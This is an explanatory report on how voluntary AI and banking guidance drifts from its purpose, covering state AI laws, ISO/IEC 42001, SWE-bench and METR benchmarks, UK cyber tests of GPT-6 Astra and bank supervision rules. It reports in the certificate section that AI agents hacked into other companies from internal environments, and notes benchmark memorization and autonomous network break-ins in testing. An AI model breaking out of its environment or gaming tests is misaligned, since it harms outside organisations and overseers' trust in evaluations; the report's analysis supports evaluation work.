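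Colorado's legislators relied on compliance with voluntary standards anyway in their AI Act of 2024. According to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026), it was the first comprehensive state law on AI and required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans. A company that broke the law would have had a defence if it had itself found and fixed the violation and otherwise complied with the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent.

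No company ever used the defence. The legislature postponed the Act from February to June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April, and the state repealed and replaced the Act on 14 May, less than seven weeks before it would have taken effect. Two months later AI Law Tracker, a compliance website, still listed the 2024 Act among its key deadlines, starting in January 2027. A company that relied on the list might have kept preparing NIST paperwork for a repealed law.

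The replacement, which does have that starting date, puts more weight on informing people. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that the law requires banks to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers the data behind a refused loan and let them correct mistakes. Whether a bank has shown a customer the data is a yes-or-no question, so a risk management framework is less relevant as an excuse. It is uncertain whether the state will enforce the law on time. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was on hold because of xAI's suit.

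The attorney general has also offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that such a statement does not bind future enforcement decisions, and asked for the promise to be written into the rules. This differs from the usual business complaint that guidance binds companies too tightly. Drug makers have relied on a similar promise from the FDA about Part 11 since 2003.

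Texas's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, is now the better example of how a NIST defence works. A court cannot hold a company liable if the company discovered its own violation through an internal review and also "substantially complies" with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. Compliance alone is therefore not enough, though people often call the provision a safe harbour. NIST wrote the framework to help organisations find problems, so using it in this defence is a fairly modest extension of its purpose.

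The choice of document is odder because NIST wrote the profile in 2024 as a supplement on systems that generate text, images and other content, while the Texas law also covers software that only predicts or scores. A lender could therefore defend a credit-scoring program by citing guidance on generative AI, although it could also cite a more suitable framework. The law refers to the profile's most recent version, so NIST can change the legal defence by editing its voluntary guidance. This could plausibly happen, since in July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the main framework.

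### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

The NIST framework has no official certificate, but ISO/IEC 42001 does. The standard, published in December 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. It requires a policy, named people in charge, a way to assess risks and effects on the public, internal audits, and a procedure for correcting mistakes. A private certifier checks these and returns each year. The standard does not require the certifier to test whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice or how often a hiring program rejects women.

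Each certificate also has a scope. The one Amazon's cloud business announced in November 2024 covered four services. One of them, Bedrock, gives customers access to models from several developers. The certificate is evidence of how Amazon manages Bedrock, but it provides little information about how other companies trained the models available there.

Anthropic announced its own certificate in January 2025 under a headline about certification "for responsible AI". The headline is defensible, since the standard is about managing AI responsibly, but a hurried reader could take it as a judgement on the models. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) recount in *AISN #79* that by August 2026, agents from both Anthropic and OpenAI had hacked into other companies from internal environments that should have been secure. Anthropic's certifier did not necessarily make a mistake, because a company can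 have a sound procedure for assessing risks and still underestimate one. The standard then requires the company to investigate and correct the cause.

A certificate doesn't guarantee that a language model is safe, just as an ISO 9001 certificate doesn't guarantee that a valve won't leak. But a factory can pressure-test a valve, while few customers can test a language model for rare, serious failures, so they are likely to rely more on the certificate.

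### How a coding test wore out

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source software projects. A model reads a description of the problem and the existing code, then writes a fix that must pass a set of hidden tests. OpenAI released this version in August 2024, after experts had removed unfair problems from an older set. Developers came to quote their scores whenever they launched a model. OpenAI stopped reporting its own scores in February 2026, and *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) advised others to do the same.

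The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why progress had slowed, OpenAI had engineers re-examine 138 problems that one of its models often failed, and they judged 59.4% of these seriously flawed. In one case, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the problem.

About 82 of the 500 problems are flawed. If a model that had never seen the answers would fail all 82, it could score at most about 84%, and the leading models had nearly reached that score. A higher score would mostly be evidence of memorization. There were already signs of memorization. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could recite details of a problem and its solution when given only the problem's identification code.

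OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited the benchmark, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. A model that scores 80.3% on such a benchmark must pass at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of the hidden tests were too strict and others accepted incomplete fixes, so a score could be too low or too high.

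This is mostly wear, but it matters more because the scores are used to assess safety. OpenAI tracks this kind of ability under its Preparedness Framework and warned that flawed tests can misrepresent "safety cases", which are arguments that a model is safe enough to use. A false ceiling on a test might make a model appear to have stopped improving just when it needed stronger safeguards.

### What METR's time horizon does not show

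METR's time horizon has had more trouble with drift. METR times skilled people on self-contained tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. It then fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer for people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. In simplified form:

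P(success) = 1 ÷ [1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵇ]

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With invented values of *h* = 4 hours and *b* = 1, the model would succeed at half of four-hour tasks, 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. A company that gave it only one-hour tasks would still have to catch failures in one task out of five.

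METR says the horizon measures a task's difficulty for people, not how long a model can work by itself. People often confuse the two, but models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people do. In January, METR (2026) published a list of other misreadings, written by one of the measure's main designers. The horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, but the margin of error ran from under two hours to more than 20. Horizons for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. Since the people METR timed were new to the code, an employee who knew it well might have needed much less time.

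Transformer's *Against the METR graph* went further, objecting to the graph's unrealistic tasks and small, biased sample of people. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that only 14 tasks fell between one and four hours, the range in which the best models improved during 2025. It argued that this was far too few to support claims about the race between the United States and China, or about when AI will match people in general.

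Those are good reasons to distrust a single model's figure, but the trend has held up better. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with more realistic uncertainty about the human times. The estimated doubling time for horizons changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that equal multiples of time are not equally hard for a model. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

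Forecasters need more from the trend than METR's data can provide. METR's designer cited a forecast by the AI Futures Project in which changing one assumption, about how the trend will accelerate, can move the arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050. There is little evidence about which value is right.

The measure has also become less reliable. In March METR (2026) reported that correcting a single modelling mistake had cut the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Older models were less affected, because the results depend more on modelling choices when few tasks remain that a model can't do. By May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR reported that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

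The update added much longer tasks, which should restore some of the benchmark's lost usefulness, and more open-ended ones. In one open-ended task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Such tasks may also help with the drift, because they test the kind of judgement that people had assumed the old figure measured.

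### Twelve break-ins on one network

*OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" in September, a rating that applies when a model can independently find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-defended systems. Three months later, the UK's AI Security Institute said its own results supported the rating for both GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

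The AI Security Institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the network's security design had been reviewed and that nobody had deliberately planted a way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, once in 5 hours 18 minutes for about $50 of computing. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) adds that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

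The test had three conditions that made a break-in easier. The models' safeguards were off, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Switching off the safeguards was right for the rating, which concerns how dangerous the model would be without them. The other two weaken the support for the rating, since a network that nobody is watching is not well defended in the ordinary sense.

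Twelve successes in 12 attempts are strong evidence about Zero Energy, because a model that succeeded only 78% of the time would have about a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. But the rating is about many systems, and all 12 attempts were on one network, so the number of attempts matters less than it seems to.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* provides some of the missing variety, since the company tested the model on a range of real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the "Elite" ones. (It did worse on "Medium" than on "Hard", at 30%, so the labels are a rough guide to what a model finds difficult.)

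On balance, the institute's result supports the rating, though it could not have justified the rating alone. It is good evidence that the models can plan and carry out a long attack without help, but much weaker evidence of how they would perform against defended networks. Accepting the rating also seems prudent, because if OpenAI has rated the model too high, it has spent money on safeguards it did not need, which is a smaller mistake than rating the model too low.

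The result would drift from its original purpose if people treated it as a measure of what the public can do with Astra, which the institute says plainly it is not. OpenAI reports that in its own tests of attempts to get round its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who keeps trying may still get through, but that is a different problem from an unprotected model with a head start.

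Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their defences. That advice is sound even if the public version of Astra refuses every request, because anyone can download an open-weight model and try to remove its safeguards. The AI Security Institute has found that the gap between open-weight models and the leading models is smaller than in 2025, when it was six to ten months, but cautioned that open-weight models might not match the most recent jumps in capability.

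Zero Energy also became outdated quickly. The institute had expected it to last "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A model first beat the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network only in April. The institute can still compare models on Zero Energy by time and cost, but a pass no longer distinguishes the best ones. A harder version with human defenders would distinguish them again and come closer to what "Critical" means.

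### NIST's work on evaluation

In January 2026 NIST published draft practices for automated benchmark tests of language models, covering how to choose a test, run it and report the results. NIST asks evaluators to decide what they want to measure before they pick a benchmark. OpenAI's coding scores and the institute's network test would both be easier to interpret if every report of them began by stating what the test was meant to measure.

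A NIST report the following month distinguished between a score as a measure of how well a model does on the particular questions in a test and as an estimate of how well it would do on all questions of that kind. The margin of error is usually wider for the estimate, because the test contains only some of the possible questions. Zero Energy is an extreme case because it gives a very precise answer about one network and hardly any answer about the rest.

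Like the risk framework, the draft is voluntary, and a legislature looking for a standard of good testing could easily adopt it. The White House has avoided that risk with its own framework for evaluating frontier models, which it announced in August 2026 but, as Hiscott and colleagues report, decided not to publish. Without access to it, auditors and plaintiffs cannot use the framework for purposes it wasn't written for, but nobody outside the government can check whether officials are doing so.

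## What has been tried to keep guidance to its purpose

The White House prevented misuse of its guidance by keeping it secret. Agencies that publish their guidance cannot do this, so they have tried milder remedies. Most are meant to stop advice from becoming a requirement, and there is little evidence on how well they work.

### Notices that guidance is not binding

The easiest remedy is to state that the guidance is not binding. The FDA prints "Contains Nonbinding Recommendations" at the top of each page of its final guidance, and says near the start that readers may use another approach if it satisfies the law. A company can quote this to an inspector, but the notice does not change how long the agency takes to approve a product or what the inspector will think of an unfamiliar method.

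Most of the people Parrillo interviewed already knew, without a notice, that the guidance was optional, and they followed it for other reasons. A notice may help compliance officers who have never thought about the difference between guidance and a rule. It does little to protect the agency in court. Judges reviewed the EPA's air-monitoring guidance, for example, even though it carried such a notice.

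American bank regulators went further. In September 2018 five agencies jointly stated that examiners would not criticise a bank for a "violation" of guidance. Two months later, banking groups petitioned for a rule, arguing that a statement would not bind future leaders and staff. The agencies agreed, and the Federal Reserve's *Role of Supervisory Guidance* (2021) made the statement "binding on the Board". The ban on such criticism covers *matters requiring attention* (MRAs), the written criticisms that a bank has to act on. The Federal Reserve also said it intended to use fewer numerical thresholds like the six-times-earnings figure, and to explain that any it used were only examples.

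One commenter asked the Federal Reserve for a safe harbour, so that examiners could not criticise a bank for doing what the guidance recommended. The Federal Reserve refused because the examples in the guidance are general and banks differ. The refusal is consistent, since guidance that banks are free to ignore should not bind examiners. But it means examiners can still criticise a bank that follows the guidance exactly.

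### What examiners may still criticise

The 2021 rule left the agencies free to act against unsafe or unlawful practices. The Federal Reserve also refused to limit criticism to such practices, because it wanted examiners to catch problems earlier. Examiners may still cite guidance in writing as an example of good practice.

If a bank prices its mortgages with a model that nobody has checked, an examiner can write that an undetected error could make the bank lend at a loss, and mention the model risk guidance as one way to check a model. The bank must then fix the problem, and the easiest way is to follow the guidance.

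One commenter doubted that "human beings" could in practice distinguish a criticism based on guidance from one that merely refers to it. The Federal Reserve thought the difference was clear. The distinction has some value, because an examiner who has to describe a danger may find that none exists. Two public interest groups had the opposite worry, that banks would feel freer to ignore guidance and that examiners would hesitate to act on imprudent practices before they became violations.

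The rule does not seem to have changed examinations much. When Federal Reserve staff later reviewed every outstanding MRA, they found that many earlier ones cited faults in procedures or documents rather than threats to a bank's safety. In November 2025, members of Congress were still complaining that examiners enforced the leveraged lending guidance. Neither fact proves that the rule failed, since an examiner can cite faulty paperwork without relying on guidance. Comparing criticisms from before and after 2021 would give better evidence, but the agencies do not seem to have published such a comparison.

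### Asking to do something else

If firms follow guidance because departing from it is risky, a safe way to ask for an exception should help. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), for which Parrillo did his research, advised agencies in Recommendation 2017-5 to give people a fair opportunity to argue for a different lawful approach, or for changing or withdrawing the guidance. In 2019, ACUS extended most of this advice to interpretive rules.

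The 2017 recommendation addresses several reasons officials rarely make exceptions. For example, a firm that disagrees with a frontline official's refusal should be able to appeal to someone senior who is not that official's direct boss, and so has less reason to protect the working relationship. When an agency accepts an alternative that others could use, it should tell them and explain why, which reduces the advantage of firms that can afford lawyers to ask for exceptions.

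The procedure takes staff time. If landowners asked for an exception in 2% of the Army Corps of Engineers' 45,000 yearly decisions and each request took 20 hours, the Corps would need 18,000 staff hours a year, or about ten full-time staff. Published decisions might later save some of that time by answering common questions, but the Corps would need the staff first.

ACUS can only advise agencies, and they can adopt the parts they like. The Federal Reserve quoted the 2017 recommendation approvingly in its 2021 rule, but told banks with concerns about guidance to discuss them with their "appropriate agency contact". For many banks, that is presumably someone involved in examining them. No one appears to have counted how many firms ask any agency for an exception, or how many get one.

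### Orders from the White House

President Trump made some of these ideas compulsory in October 2019 with Executive Order 13891. Agencies had to put their guidance in a searchable online database and could not rely on documents they left out. They also had to let the public petition for changes and seek comments on the most significant documents before issuing them. The order did not cover independent regulators such as the Federal Reserve, so it could not have helped with the banking cases.

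President Biden revoked the order 15 months later, on his first day in office, with Executive Order 13992. *Unleashing American Energy* (Trump, 2025) revoked Biden's order on Trump's first day back in office. It is unclear whether this reinstated the original order, but the Justice Department soon restored its own limits on the use of guidance.

A central database is useful under any president, because firms have to find guidance before they can challenge it. Requiring formal approval could stop an agency from making policy through a casual letter, but it also slows urgent advice, and the order did not last long enough to show which effect was larger.

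Presidents can also change what guidance contains. Trump (2025), in *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*, gave bank regulators 180 days to remove "reputation risk" from their guidance and manuals, to the extent the law allowed. This was a quick way to stop examiners from using a vague concept against lawful businesses. Another president could use the same power to restore the concept, or to remove a sound but unpopular warning.

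### New limits on bank examiners

The banking agencies have recently tried to change what examiners write. The Federal Reserve (2025) announced new principles for its examiners that November, and its supervision chiefs expanded them in April 2026. The OCC (2026) and the FDIC then issued a joint rule, which took effect on 2 November. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026). Because the Federal Reserve's standards are guidance, a future head of supervision could reverse them with another memo.

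The joint rule narrows the exception that the 2021 rule had left open. A practice now counts as "unsafe or unsound" only if it meets both parts of a test:

1. It is contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation.
2. It has materially harmed the bank's finances or, if continued, is likely to do so or to create a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund.

For an MRA, the harm only has to be something the agency could reasonably expect under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions. Examiners can also issue one for a substantive violation of banking law.

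Examiners could still treat guidance as a standard under the first part of the test. Commenters asked for a list of generally accepted standards, but the agencies left them to examiners' judgement. The agencies said that banks need not adopt best practices, but an examiner who wants to know what prudent banks do may still consult the agencies' own guidance, because it is the most convenient description available.

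Lesser concerns become *supervisory observations*, which a bank is free to ignore. Examiners are not allowed to demand a plan in response, track what the bank does, or turn an observation into an MRA merely because the bank declined to act. But the OCC and the FDIC can use the facts behind an observation to support the bank's rating. This gives a bank that cares about its rating a reason to follow optional advice, which is how force drift usually begins.

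*Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) tells the Federal Reserve's examiners to write each Matter Requiring Attention (MRA) so that a typical bank employee can understand what is wrong and what a satisfactory state would look like. This might have helped the bankers who could not tell how much validation examiners wanted. If a bank finds a serious problem itself and promptly starts a reasonable fix, examiners should normally record only an observation, which gives banks a reason to be candid.

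Examiners should also generally rely on a bank's internal auditors to confirm that a problem is fixed, unless those auditors are ineffective. This avoids repeating tests. It also makes the auditors' report the main evidence of the fix, so an examiner has to judge whether the auditors tested the fix or only reviewed its paperwork.

The agencies disagree about whether to quantify harm. Guynn and Williams say that the Federal Reserve is developing quantitative tests of "significant harm", such as a loss that would leave a bank less than well capitalised. The OCC and the FDIC decided that requiring examiners to quantify future harm would give a "false sense of precision". That caution is understandable after the trouble with six times earnings. But two examiners can easily disagree about what "material" means, especially as the agencies set the bar higher for small, simple banks and declined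 to publish a table showing how much higher.

### Costs and early results

Critics of the joint rule told the agencies that poor procedures can be an early sign of financial trouble, and that once harm is likely, it may be too late to prevent it. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr (not the software expert of the same name in the Toyota case) has also warned against narrowing oversight, according to Orrick's *Fed issues new supervisory principles as Fed Governor Barr cautions against narrowing oversight* (2025).

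Both sides cite Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its investments and depositors fled. Bowman, in *Modernizing financial regulation*, notes that dozens of supervisory findings were outstanding at the time, and concludes that more findings do not mean better supervision. The OCC and the FDIC say that their new standard would have allowed an MRA in 2022, because a large rise in rates was reasonably foreseeable. That is probably true, but the old standards allowed one too. The example is a better argument for telling examiners to concentrate on large risks than for making criticism harder.

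The OCC expects the rule to save the 986 institutions it supervises more than $100 million in total, partly because they will need fewer consultants. It accepts that examiners might notice some risks later, leading to larger losses or even a failure, but thinks this unlikely. The FDIC first estimated that Silicon Valley Bank's failure would cost its insurance fund about $20 billion. If the rule saved $100 million a year, an increase of roughly half a percentage point in the annual chance of one such failure would cancel out the savings, and nobody can measure a change that small.

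The reforms would be better judged by how often examiners had warned a bank about the problem that later caused it a large loss than by the number of MRAs. That number will almost certainly fall because the agencies have made MRAs harder to issue, and it would fall even if examiners were missing serious risks. It was also falling before the changes. According to PYMNTS's *Fed’s Outstanding Supervisory Findings Fall as Banks Remain ‘Sound and Resilient’*, outstanding findings at the Federal Reserve dropped in the first half of the year, apparently 2025, months before it announced its principles.

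### Stated purposes and exclusions

Authors can also try to prevent drift by stating the guidance's purpose in the text. Such a statement is easy to write, but people often pass on a score or a certificate without it. The payment card industry, for example, turned FIRST's severity scores into a pass mark despite FIRST's warning about them. The statement is more useful once a dispute has begun, as evidence of what the authors meant.

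A list of exclusions is harder to ignore because it states definitely what the guidance does not cover. But it also leaves a gap. When the banking agencies left generative AI out of their 2026 model risk guidance, state regulators and the OCC each produced materials to cover it. Whoever fills such a gap may know less about the subject than the original writers did.

The joint rule on unsafe practices shows how authors can find a necessary exclusion before publishing. The draft definition covered individual bankers as well as banks. Commenters noticed that one person's misconduct would rarely do material harm to a very large bank, so a reckless lender there might escape any penalty and then do the same thing at a small bank. The agencies dropped individuals from the final rule. The commenters found the problem by applying the definition to a particular case, which a committee writing guidance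 could do without a formal comment period.

### Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

Guidance with an expiry date lapses unless someone renews it. People who benefit from an outdated text can no longer keep it just by blocking its revision. They have to get it renewed, and opponents can end it by blocking the renewal. Expiry dates suit guidance written for a temporary problem. The FDA tied much of its COVID-19 guidance to the public health emergency, and when the emergency ended in 2023, it let some documents lapse and kept others for longer.

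Setting an expiry date for guidance is riskier when the problem it addresses is permanent. A busy agency may let good advice lapse by accident, and firms may put off investing in a method that might lose official support. The older rules that apply again after the guidance expires may also be worse than the guidance. If the FDA's 2003 guidance on electronic records had expired after five years, companies would have faced the full 1997 rule again.

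Scheduled review avoids this danger because the text stays in force in the meantime. ISO reviews each of its international standards at least every five years, and its national members vote on whether to confirm, revise or withdraw it. Confirmation can be sensible, but it requires no change. In 2021, members confirmed the 2015 edition of ISO 9001. Five years is also a long time in AI. ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023, so its first review could come as late as 2028.

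Evidence on whether compulsory reviews lead to real revision is limited, and most of it concerns regulations rather than guidance. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office studied reviews at nine US agencies and found that compulsory reviews usually led to no change, while voluntary ones more often led to action. Agencies presumably choose to review rules they already suspect are faulty, so this does not show that compulsion makes reviews worse, but it does suggest that scheduling a review is not enough to ensure revision.

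A review is also unlikely to detect drift if the reviewers only reread the document. Somebody could have reread the 2011 model risk guidance every year and found its principles sound, as the bankers did, without learning that examiners were applying it to sanctions lists. Reviewers would need to ask examiners, auditors and firms how they use the text. A commenter asked the OCC and the FDIC to do something like this by seeking public views on the joint rule after about 36 months. The agencies said they could not promise to, but would consider feedback from banks.

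California's SB 53 requires the state's technology department to reassess the law's main definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department can look at new evidence about which models are dangerous and advise replacing the computing threshold, but only the legislature can act on that advice.
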